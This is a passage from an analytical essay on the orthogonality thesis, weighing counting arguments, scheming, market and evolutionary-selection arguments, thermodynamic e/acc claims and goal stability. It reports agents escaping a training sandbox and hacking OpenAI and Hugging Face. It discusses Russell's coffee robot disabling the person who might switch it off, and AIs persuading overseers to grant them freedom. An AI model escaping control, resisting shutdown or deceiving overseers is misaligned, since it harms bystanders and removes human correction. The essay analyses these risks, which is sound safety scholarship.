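The belief that real systems will probably turn out well, for whatever reason, contradicts only the default-misalignment claim. They might turn out well because they learn from human writing, for example, or because customers avoid products that mistreat them. The AI researcher Nora Belrose expects future AIs to be "much more aligned than humans", because people will have far more control over them than over one another. Her reason fits the constructibility version, since people with that much control over an AI's goals could also give it bad ones.

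The hope of benevolence by default also depends on what counts as special effort. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any breakthrough in alignment, because OpenAI released the models, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This improvement is evidence for benevolence by default if the fixes were ordinary product development. If they were safety work, it shows that safety work can succeed, but is little evidence of what would happen without it. Counting the fixes as ordinary makes the hope more plausible, but the hope then depends on companies continuing to make them.

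### When one hostile system is enough

So far the hope has been about a typical superintelligence. But if one hostile system could do irreparable harm, a good outcome requires all of them to be benevolent. Suppose that each of *n* systems is benevolent with probability *p*, and that whether one fails has no bearing on whether another does. The probability that all of them are benevolent is

*p*^*n*.

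With 50 systems at 98% each, this is about 36%. At 99.9% each, it is about 95% for 50 systems but about 37% for a thousand.

Bare possibility starts to matter here. If every superintelligence must be benevolent, *p* is exactly 1 and people can build as many as they like. Anyone who accepts that exceptions are possible has to consider how common they will be and how many systems people will build, because even a rare exception becomes likely with enough attempts.

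The calculation assumes that failures are unrelated, which is probably wrong if many systems are copies of one model or come from the same training method. In the extreme case, all 50 systems turn out the same way, so the chance that every one is benevolent rises from 36% to 98%, and the chance that every one is hostile is 2%.

The other assumption is that nobody can stop a hostile system. Benevolent systems might be able to, but if all the systems fail together, there are none left to do it. If failures are unrelated and each of 50 systems has a 98% chance of being benevolent, the chance that no more than three are hostile is also about 98%. If 47 benevolent systems could always contain three hostile ones, the outlook would be as good as if all 50 turned out alike. Whether they could depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. A defender might have to protect every city's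 water supply from an attacker that needs to poison only one.

Malicious builders are a separate problem, because the hope concerns systems that people build without special effort. A dictator who trains a machine to crush his opponents is making a special effort to make it bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that malicious people make even a well-aligned machine dangerous, if "aligned" means that it tries to do what its designers or users want. Someone who controlled such a machine might use it to take over secretly, or to manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leader. If several people had one, any of them could try to subjugate everyone else. A machine that ignores its users' wishes can't reliably carry out their plans. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

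A machine that was benevolent in the accelerationists' sense might not have this problem. If it treated people well whatever its owner wanted, it would refuse to help the dictator. But an optimist who claims that superintelligence will be benevolent whoever builds it must reject the constructibility version, because the claim implies that a dictator with the skill to build a superintelligence could not build one that shared his goals. By Armstrong's argument from the range of human goals, people could probably give a human-level AI the wish to dominate others. The optimist would have to explain why this becomes impossible at some level above human intelligence.

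A hope that covers only well-meaning builders is consistent with the constructibility version, but it offers no protection against anyone else who learns to build a superintelligence.

### Counting possible goals

Pessimists can make the opposite mistake and infer from the number of possible goals that misalignment is likely. In its simplest form, the counting argument is that a superintelligence could have any of an enormous number of goals, only a tiny fraction of which are good for people, so it will probably have a bad one. The premise is roughly the possibility version, and the conclusion is the default-misalignment claim. The conclusion follows only if you also assume that training doesn't strongly favour the good goals.

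Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, considers this inference central to Yudkowsky's pessimism. One piece of evidence is a line from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which calls a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges compares the argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than assembling them at random. The proteins people use to see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. AI developers also start from earlier systems and vast amounts of human writing. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still produce a disaster, but not that the size of the space makes one inevitable.

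Yudkowsky and Soares also have a narrower argument. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these motives would produce a red barn. They would lead to different behaviour only later, when the AI was more intelligent or had more control over its surroundings. Their real example is evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, yet few people are eager to donate to sperm banks. The argument considers only goals that fit the AI's training, so it does not depend on drawing a mind at random. But the fact that many motives fit does not show that the harmful ones are more likely.

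Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. People can have many possible motives for sharing cookies, perhaps most of them ungenerous, but nobody suspects poison without a specific reason. The comparison is a little too favourable to AI, because people have long experience of coworkers and none of superintelligences. But it does show that a list of possible motives is a poor guide to what someone wants.

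The most detailed criticism concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two counting arguments for expecting it. The strict one is that most possible models that do well in training are schemers, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" one, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think that training avoids them.

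Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A neural network overfits when it memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, so by the same reasoning networks should nearly always overfit. Their counterexample is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing the answers to only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, the fraction that also get even half of the rest right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

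In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Many were very similar to a network that ordinary training had found, which scored 98.5% on new data. Harmful networks could likewise be possible but rare in practice.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all outcomes as equally likely in the absence of a reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random straight line joining two points on the same circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the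 triangle is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. All three methods treat the possibilities as equally likely, so a "random line" is ambiguous, and a "random goal" is at least as ambiguous.

One response is to give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language. In a programming language with a one-bit command for "care about human welfare", that goal would be extremely simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) warns of catastrophe but concedes that a suitable choice of language can make a goal's probability as large or small as one likes. It adds that a useful answer would require knowing more about the "language"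 that a real training process uses.

Some defenders of the counting argument think that the parody counts the wrong things. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. A simple pattern uses less of a network's capacity and leaves the rest free to vary, so more networks implement it. If you count networks instead of functions, you should expect them to learn simple patterns such as addition. Byrnes thinks that this kind of counting still suggests a reason to worry about an AI's goals. A design that leaves the goal to chance is simpler than one that specifies helpfulness, and an AI with almost any goal could do well in training by scheming. Testing on new examples would not distinguish a schemer from an honest system, because both would get them right. He adds that if this sort of scheming is not a realistic possibility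 for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

One reviewer had praised the overfitting parallel highly, but cut their rating of the essay from +9 to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment. They still doubted that "counting" was the right word once some possibilities get more weight than others. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every guess about its bias is wrong, but you can be confident that it is near 60%. The reviewer also mentioned an AI trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right instead of looking for the coin, much like the AI that paints barns for the wrong reason. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix this.

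The 2026 post on Bertrand's paradox led to a similar exchange. A commenter argued that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of measuring the space of goals, unless someone had built a preference for them into the measure. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and offered an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably only a tiny fraction would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces friendliness as easily. By the end, the author agreed that counting gives some evidence, and the commenter agreed that most of the work is finding out how training changes the odds.

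If that is right, the possibility of countless bad goals cannot establish the default-misalignment claim. Rejecting the counting argument does not establish benevolence by default either, because it leaves the probability of misalignment unknown. Belrose and Pope estimate the probability of scheming at "perhaps 0.1% or less". To support that estimate they need positive evidence about training, such as their point that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. Their estimate doesn't cover other ways of treating people badly. And if a 0.1% chance applied independently to each of 50 systems, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one was a schemer.

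## Do the main accelerationist arguments deny the thesis at all?

An optimist who has dismissed the counting argument still needs a reason to expect superintelligent systems to treat people well. Accelerationists and their allies have drawn such reasons from markets, physics and the history of the human mind. Almost none of the best-known arguments of this kind bear on whether the orthogonality thesis is true, and one of them starts from a premise very similar to the thesis.

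### Buyers, liability and dogs

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc, argued in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that markets favor safe and reliable AI. He said that whoever deploys an AI system is, or at least should be, liable for what it does. In his view, a company that has to pay for its AI's mistakes won't want to buy an unreliable system, so developers of safe and reliable ones will take customers from careless rivals. Fridman read out a proposal from a group of AI researchers that companies and governments should devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. Verdon called the figure arbitrary. He expected companies to spend whatever it takes to be reliable enough to compete, and outside auditors to appear because customers will want proof.

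Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution among AI systems will favour ones that act against human interests. When Fridman raised this argument, Verdon compared AI development to the domestication of dogs. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and developers now do something similar when they keep running the AI models that people find useful. Verdon thinks this selection pressure gives people a chance to produce highly aligned AI.

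Verdon's argument about market selection assumes that AI systems could turn out badly. If every superintelligence had to be kind, there would be no need for a market to select the kind ones. Verdon also describes human intelligence as one point in a very large space of possible intelligences, and says that the written principles a developer gives a language model are in effect its culture. Both remarks are consistent with the possibility and constructibility versions of the thesis. Of the claims in this debate, his argument contradicts only the default-misalignment claim.

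If the market worked especially well on powerful systems, it could make the independence version false as a side effect. Buyers might examine a system that runs a power grid much more carefully than one that recommends films, and the most intelligent systems would then tend to be the best behaved. The cause would be the buyers' scrutiny rather than the systems' intelligence. Airliners are likewise more complicated than bicycles and safer per mile, but they are safer because people check them more carefully.

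How well the market works depends partly on whether buyers can detect faults. Suppose that out of 100 AI systems, 60 are sound, 30 have faults that a buyer would notice, and 10 have faults that show up only in rare circumstances. If buyers reject the 30, the proportion of faulty systems on sale falls from 40% to about 14%. That is an improvement, but every remaining fault is hidden. Hendrycks points out that appearing useful can help a product spread just as being useful does. An AI that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so would sell as well as an honest one.

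Fridman objected that buyers often lack information and that some sellers are dishonest. Verdon replied that this is why free speech and the free flow of information matter. These help once somebody knows about a fault. In July 2026, though, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the training environment meant to isolate them, worked out how to coordinate, and hacked OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. The agents were still in training, so customers had not yet had a chance to reject them.

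Hugging Face was also a bystander, and markets protect bystanders less well than buyers. Verdon calls an AI "aligned" if it does what its user wants, but such an AI can still harm others, since an advertiser may want one that manipulates people. Hendrycks compares the likely result to successful companies that pollute. Verdon proposes liability, which would make whoever deploys an AI pay for harm to others. Many of the researchers he disagrees with also want this, and it was on the list that Fridman read to him.

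US law is still unclear on who is liable when AI harms outsiders, and the Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an October editorial that broadly sides with the optimists, urges Congress to clarify this. The editorial also partly supports Verdon. It reports that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests, and that recent incidents came mostly from flaws in engineering and oversight that known methods can fix. AI companies have agreed to independent audits, as he predicted, although they did so at a White House meeting and not simply because customers asked.

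Even a clear law would give companies too little incentive to prevent very large harms, and nobody would be left to sue if a product killed everyone. If a company worth $10 billion sells a product with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $100 million, and it has at most a thousandth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage.

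### Who does the selecting?

Hendrycks agrees with Verdon that AI development is a kind of evolution. He takes the conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Web browsers have evolved in this sense, as developers copied what worked in Chrome and users abandoned Internet Explorer. AI systems also meet the conditions, since developers build many different ones, base new models on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

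Hendrycks mentions the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form, where copies have exactly the same trait as the original, it is

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*.

Here *z* could be how well an AI system treats people, and *w* the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems that treat people well tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Verdon expects it to be positive, and Hendrycks expects it to be negative.

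Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, which spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options. Even if it seldom breaks the law, it can earn more when doing so is profitable, and other companies will copy the approach. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, gives a milder example. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors is selfish in this sense, because it reduces human control.

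A small advantage in copying can decide which agents dominate if it lasts. Suppose honest and unscrupulous agents start in equal numbers, and the unscrupulous ones leave 10% more copies in each generation. After 50 generations they outnumber the honest ones by about 117 to one. Hendrycks notes that many generations of AI could pass in the time it takes to raise a child, and perhaps in minutes. But the same arithmetic would support Verdon's argument if buyers and courts gave honest agents the 10% advantage.

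The disagreement is therefore mostly about who selects. Breeders decided which dogs had puppies, and the dogs had little influence over what the breeders wanted. The comparison with dogs is fair as long as people decide which AI systems to run. Hendrycks expects people to give up that role gradually. A company checks its AI's work carefully at first, finds nothing wrong for months, and stops checking to save money. Later the AI helps to design its successors, and some systems become good at persuading their overseers to give them more freedom, which would make them harder to domesticate than wolves were.

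Verdon also doubts that AI working alone would drive out people working with AI, because the combination is so powerful. Hendrycks grants that varied groups often make better decisions, but only if every member has something to contribute. He writes that a jury may be more accurate than a single expert, but not if it mixes adults with toddlers. Whether people would still have something to contribute depends on how far AI overtakes them.

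I don't see how either side could settle this from general principles. Hendrycks's argument depends on competition being stronger than the institutions that restrain it, and he accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent this. Verdon's depends on buyers and courts rewarding good behaviour even when it is hard to observe. Neither argument requires the orthogonality thesis to be false. Hendrycks even allows that some developers may build altruistic AI, but he worries that less altruistic systems will outcompete it.

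### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon thinks that markets are one example of something much more general. The notes on e/acc that he wrote as beff start with the physics of energy and end with advice about how to live:

1. Matter with a supply of energy rearranges itself so as to capture more of it. The notes call this "dissipative adaptation" and refer to the physicist Jeremy England.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, which for this purpose means roughly waste heat. Things that copy themselves are good at this, so evolution is a special case.
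3. Intelligence emerged because it helps living things to find patterns, and so to find resources. Companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale.
4. Higher forms of intelligence will therefore tend to win. People needn't worry about creating "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them.
5. People should follow "the will of the universe" and help the process to go faster.

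The second step claims more than the physics does. The notes cite work by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. For a system exchanging heat with surroundings at temperature *T*, one form of Crooks's result is

*P*(a sequence of events) / *P*(the same sequence backwards) = e^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *Q* is the heat that the events release and *k* is a constant. A burning match releases a great deal of heat, so the chance of its smoke and ash turning back into a match is negligible. This is a comparison between burning and unburning. It doesn't tell you whether anyone will strike the match, or whether a world with more fires is more likely than a world with fewer.

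England used this kind of reasoning to study life. His 2013 paper on the statistical physics of self-replication derives a limit on how fast something can copy itself, given how quickly the copies fall apart and how much entropy the process produces. A fast-growing bacterium has to produce at least a certain amount of entropy, but producing that much doesn't make it grow. In later work, England suggested that matter driven by an outside source of energy can settle into arrangements that look adapted to absorbing it. This might help to explain how life began, but it isn't a theory of what intelligent machines will want or a proof that civilisations grow.

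Suppose, though, that the notes are right and the future belongs to whatever captures the most energy. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be very good at capturing energy, and would want more and more power stations to run its factories. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that agents with a wide range of other goals would want them too. Selection for capturing energy would favour a kind, energetic civilisation over a lazy one, but not over a paperclip maximiser that captured just as much.

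So the argument leaves the possibility, weak, strong and constructibility versions alone. It could count against the independence version, if the most intelligent systems that survive are also the ones that most want to grow. That would be a link between intelligence and goals, but not a link with benevolence. (Nick Land makes a bolder claim, that intelligence comes to seek more intelligence.)

The remark about zombies does address one fear, that machines might replace people and leave a universe in which nobody experiences anything. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious one but has no inner life. The notes suggest, without offering evidence, that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes some threshold, which would make highly intelligent zombies rare. If a zombie behaved exactly like a conscious being, it would also capture as much energy, so it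 could be at a disadvantage only if it took more resources to build or run. And a conscious machine could still be cruel, as human tyrants have been.

Selection often favours things that are bad for someone. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke's behaviour is extremely well adapted, but it is bad for the ant. In a comment on Verdon's notes, a reader made a similar point by imagining a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nutrients to the soil.

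Verdon responds by changing what counts as success. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he says that e/acc and effective altruism both aim to do good but disagree about how to measure it. He thinks effective altruists measure pleasure and suffering, and he considers that too easy to game because someone could score well by scrolling through TikTok for ever. He prefers to measure a civilisation by its energy, which is physical and objective. One of e/acc's aims is to climb the Kardashev scale, on which a Type I civilisation produces as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, and a Type II civilisation harnesses the Sun's whole output.

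With that measure, the argument does support optimism, because if physics favours growth, and growth is what makes a future good, then physics favours good futures. But a solar system full of machines calculating digits of pi would score far higher than the Earth does today, even if it contained no people, so the score doesn't show whether superintelligent systems will treat people well. An accelerationist who values growth or intelligence above everything else doesn't need these systems to be benevolent by default, and can be cheerful about futures that would horrify most people who hope they will be.

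Verdon doesn't seem to hold that view consistently. He also told Fridman that the likeliest future is one in which people augment themselves with AI, that growth makes people more cooperative, and that human flourishing is one of e/acc's goals. These are predictions about people, and they don't follow from thermodynamics. They are harder to defend because he refuses to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, on the grounds that civilisation is too chaotic for such forecasts and the laws of physics are our only guide. If he is right about that, nobody can be confident that the market will produce aligned AI either.

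### Intelligence without ambition

Some optimists are reassured that AI didn't evolve by natural selection. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people expect intelligent machines to seize power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors, for whom intelligence was a route to status and offspring. But intelligence doesn't create the drive, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Zador and LeCun say that since AI systems didn't evolve as we did, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

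The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same case in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He writes that fearing superintelligent machines will enslave us is like fearing that jets will swoop down and carry off our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argues that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", so a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

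In 2015, Pinker accused writers of AI dystopias of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, a remark Shermer (2017) quotes with approval in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats his explanation that megalomaniacs come from natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate.

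This is very nearly Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom argues that nobody can assume a superintelligence will be kind, because intelligence and goals are separate. Pinker and LeCun use the same premise to argue that nobody can assume it will be power-hungry. Both conclusions follow, since if intelligence and goals can vary freely, a superintelligent shmoo and a superintelligent paperclip maximiser are both possible. LeCun and Zador also need something like the constructibility version, because they expect people to choose the goals.

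An optimist who uses this argument gives up the argument that intelligence makes a machine want what is good, whether by discovering moral truths or in some other way. If intelligence doesn't make a machine want power, it is hard to see why it would make a machine want what is good. One could reply that intelligence leads to kindness but not to ambition, but that would need a separate argument, which Pinker's example of jets and LeCun's example of horns don't provide.

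Pinker doesn't always keep intelligence and goals separate. Later in the same extract, he discusses an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town without regard for who drowns. He calls such stories self-refuting because intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and the ability to understand what a speaker means. In this wider sense, the dam controller isn't very intelligent.

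But it matters whose goals are in conflict. Flooding the town is stupid if the controller's goals include both a steady water level and a safe town. If its only goal is a steady water level, it has no conflict to resolve, though it might understand that the engineers wanted the town to survive, just as a burglar understands that the householder wants to keep the silver. Pinker could insist that an intelligent system must also care about what people meant, but he would then be including good goals in the definition of intelligence, which contradicts his own claim that goals are extraneous to it.

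Marc Andreessen, the investor who championed e/acc, argues instead that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive and won't come alive any more than a toaster will (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because billions of years of evolution have not prepared AI to fight for survival.

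Andreessen may mean only that machines have no feelings or cravings. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that, because they don't think a machine needs feelings to have a goal. A chess program has the goal of checkmate, and nobody thinks it is alive. If he means instead that no machine can pursue a result, the chess program is a counterexample.

He might still hold that no superintelligent machine could be an agent. He would then be denying the constructibility version, since nobody could build a superintelligence with any final goal. But this wouldn't show that superintelligence is benevolent by default either, because a machine without final goals wouldn't have the goal of making people happy. It would be a tool, and its safety would depend on who used it.

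The claim that AI hasn't evolved also fits poorly with Verdon's claim that it is evolving now. If the market is a form of selection, AI systems face a test of survival, since people keep the successful ones running and delete the others. That selection might produce something as docile as a spaniel, but an optimist who relies on this possibility can't also say that selection has nothing to do with AI.

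### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that the whole discussion of urges misses the point. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of an online argument about the *Scientific American* article, he describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Call the probability of being switched off *ε*, and let the coffee be worth 1. The robot's expected reward is

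1 − *ε* if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it presses the button.

Pressing the button is better for any *ε* above zero, because the robot can't fetch the coffee when it is switched off. This is instrumental convergence in its simplest form. The robot doesn't hate anyone, and it has no survival instinct or drive to dominate.

Zador replied that attacking people is dangerous, because they retaliate. LeCun replied that designers would put safeguards into the robot's objective, so that harming someone cost it more than the coffee was worth. Either way, pressing the button now has some cost *c*, and the robot will press it only if

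*c* < *ε*.

If the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty equal to 5% of the coffee's value is enough to protect the person. Russell's result is correct for the robot he described, and LeCun is right that a sensible designer would build a different one.

But a penalty covers only what the designer thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there were too many caveats to write them all in, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

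LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that people could add new terms to its objective when it misbehaved. He said that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses, which have no intelligence. He also claimed that a second machine, built only to stop the first, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

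Some of these arguments are better than others. The robot has no reason to survive once it has fetched the coffee, but a machine told to make as much money as possible never finishes its job. Adding new terms to the objective works well as long as the machine doesn't stop people from adding them. The specialised guard might win a direct fight, but somebody has to give it the right objective too. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, tried to summarise the debate and thought Russell was partly concerned that the guards would be armed and could be misaligned themselves.

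LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but nobody would be stupid enough to build. Russell offered Facebook as a counterexample. LeCun, who then worked there, had mentioned that the company had stopped telling its system to maximise clicks. Russell said that this proved his point, since a system that reached billions of people had been given the wrong objective. LeCun could reasonably say that the example supported his own view, because the company noticed the mistake and changed the objective. He expected mistakes with AI as with any new technology, and recalled that early jetliners lost their wings. People could learn from those crashes because each one harmed only a small part of the world's population.

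Russell added that some harms are harder to correct than others. Governments can measure and tax pollution, but it is much harder to put a price on the harm done by a system that manipulates what people believe and want. This is also a problem for Verdon's liability argument, since a court can't easily award damages for a harm that nobody can measure.

Bengio wondered whether the two sides really disagreed that much. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell wasn't, given what was at stake. The alignment researcher Alex Turner complained on his website, TurnTrout, that the participants never realised they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for a realistic AI, or that training will teach it to seek power. I think he is right. Russell showed that a harmless-looking goal can lead to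 harm, which supports a claim about possibility, while LeCun was predicting what engineers would do.

LeCun's prediction also makes the meaning of "by default" somewhat unclear. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who largely agreed with him, asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share our values, and in the same message called aligning them a research challenge. Brakes are standard on cars because engineers developed them and the law requires them. If safeguards on a superintelligence need a research programme, LeCun and Rossi are predicting that special effort will succeed.

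LeCun has remained optimistic since leaving Meta. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that machines will certainly match human intelligence in every domain one day, and compares future AI to a staff of research assistants. They may be better scientists than we are, he says, but "we will still be their boss", because we use these tools to help ourselves. Plenty of people do manage staff who are cleverer than they are, but the comparison assumes that the staff will keep accepting instructions, which Russell questioned with his robot example.

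In September 2026, Pinker wrote an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate about the dangers of AI. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker still thinks that the paperclip maximiser confuses intelligence with a desire for dominance. This isn't a fair description of the thought experiment, in which the maximiser wants paperclips and threatens people because they are in the way, not because it wants to rule them.

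But Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. Scott Alexander took up the first admission in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker had argued that intelligence is a collection of separate skills, not a quantity that can keep increasing. Alexander replied that AI models that are better at one thing are usually better at others, and cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in their test scores. Their dispute is about how capable machines will become, and neither man needs to deny that a very capable machine could have bad goals.

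Pinker takes seriously risks including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. To keep people safe, he relies on careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, liability and human control, rather than on machines' lack of ambition.

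## Can a final goal stay fixed while intelligence grows?

Careful engineers could give a machine a good goal and still fail if that goal changed by the time the machine became superintelligent. Such changes also threaten the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which includes the goal-stability claim that an agent can keep its final goal as it grows more intelligent. Refuting that claim would not refute the possibility version, because an agent that keeps a goal only briefly still has the goal during that time.

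Goal stability is probably the easiest part of the strong version to attack. What people care about changes a good deal between the ages of five and fifty, and it isn't obvious why a machine's goals should be more stable.

### The murder pill

The usual argument for stability is that an agent judges a change to its goals by its current goals. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who doesn't want people to die. He refuses a pill that would make him want to commit murder, because he expects that he would then kill people. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about human welfare, because it would make fewer paperclips afterwards.

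The argument covers only final goals. A paperclip maximiser that found a cheaper metal would readily stop trying to buy steel, since steel was only a means to making paperclips. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, provided some successor has the same final goals.

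To make the argument more exact, let *V*₀ be the formula by which an agent now scores states of the world, *V*₁ the formula it will use tomorrow, and *s*₁ tomorrow's state. An agent like Gandhi chooses whatever leads to the highest expected total of

*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + *V*₀(*s*₃) + …

Another kind of agent might score each day by what it will want on that day:

*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + …

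Suppose an agent makes 100 paperclips a day and is offered a pill that would make it want grains of sand to exist instead. If it judges the future by its current goal, it will refuse, because taking the pill would mean 100 fewer paperclips a day. If it judges the future by the goal it would have after taking the pill, it will accept, because the world already contains an enormous amount of sand. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes from a formal version of this argument that the ability to modify oneself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges the future by its current goal.

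The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that some common kinds of AI don't meet these conditions. A "model-free" learner repeats whatever has earned it reward, without predicting where its actions will lead. Q-learning, a standard training method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will choose the best actions afterwards, so it overlooks changes that would make the agent choose differently. A goal can also favour its own replacement, a particular risk when the machine has learned the goal from data.

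*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) found that self-modification can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially if the agent is imperfect at choosing the best action, but not if its only flaw is inaccurate knowledge. With exponential growth, a hypothetical error of 1% that grows by a tenth with each rewrite would pass 100% after 49 rewrites.

The argument that agents will protect their goals applies best to agents that are already excellent planners. A system on its way to superintelligence might accidentally change its goals several times, then firmly protect whichever goal it had when it became able to do so.

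Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more philosophical objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal makes no mistake about means and ends. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day and doesn't press it. On the second day she stops because she no longer wants a blue wall, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

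A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that Marian's mistake comes on the first day, when she wants a blue wall and knowingly makes a choice that will prevent it. This seems right if she wants the wall to be blue, but it is less clear if she wants to paint it only for as long as she cares. Southan accepted in the discussion that superintelligent systems might keep their goals for other reasons. In any case, the strong version requires only that an agent can keep its goal, and an agent that is free to abandon its goal can also keep it.

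### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- **Signalling:** if others can see what the agent wants, it may get better deals by coming to value keeping its word for its own sake.
- **Others' preferences:** someone may care what the agent wants, and the agent may change its goals to please or frustrate them.
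- **Preferences about its own goals:** it may want to become the sort of agent that compassion motivates.
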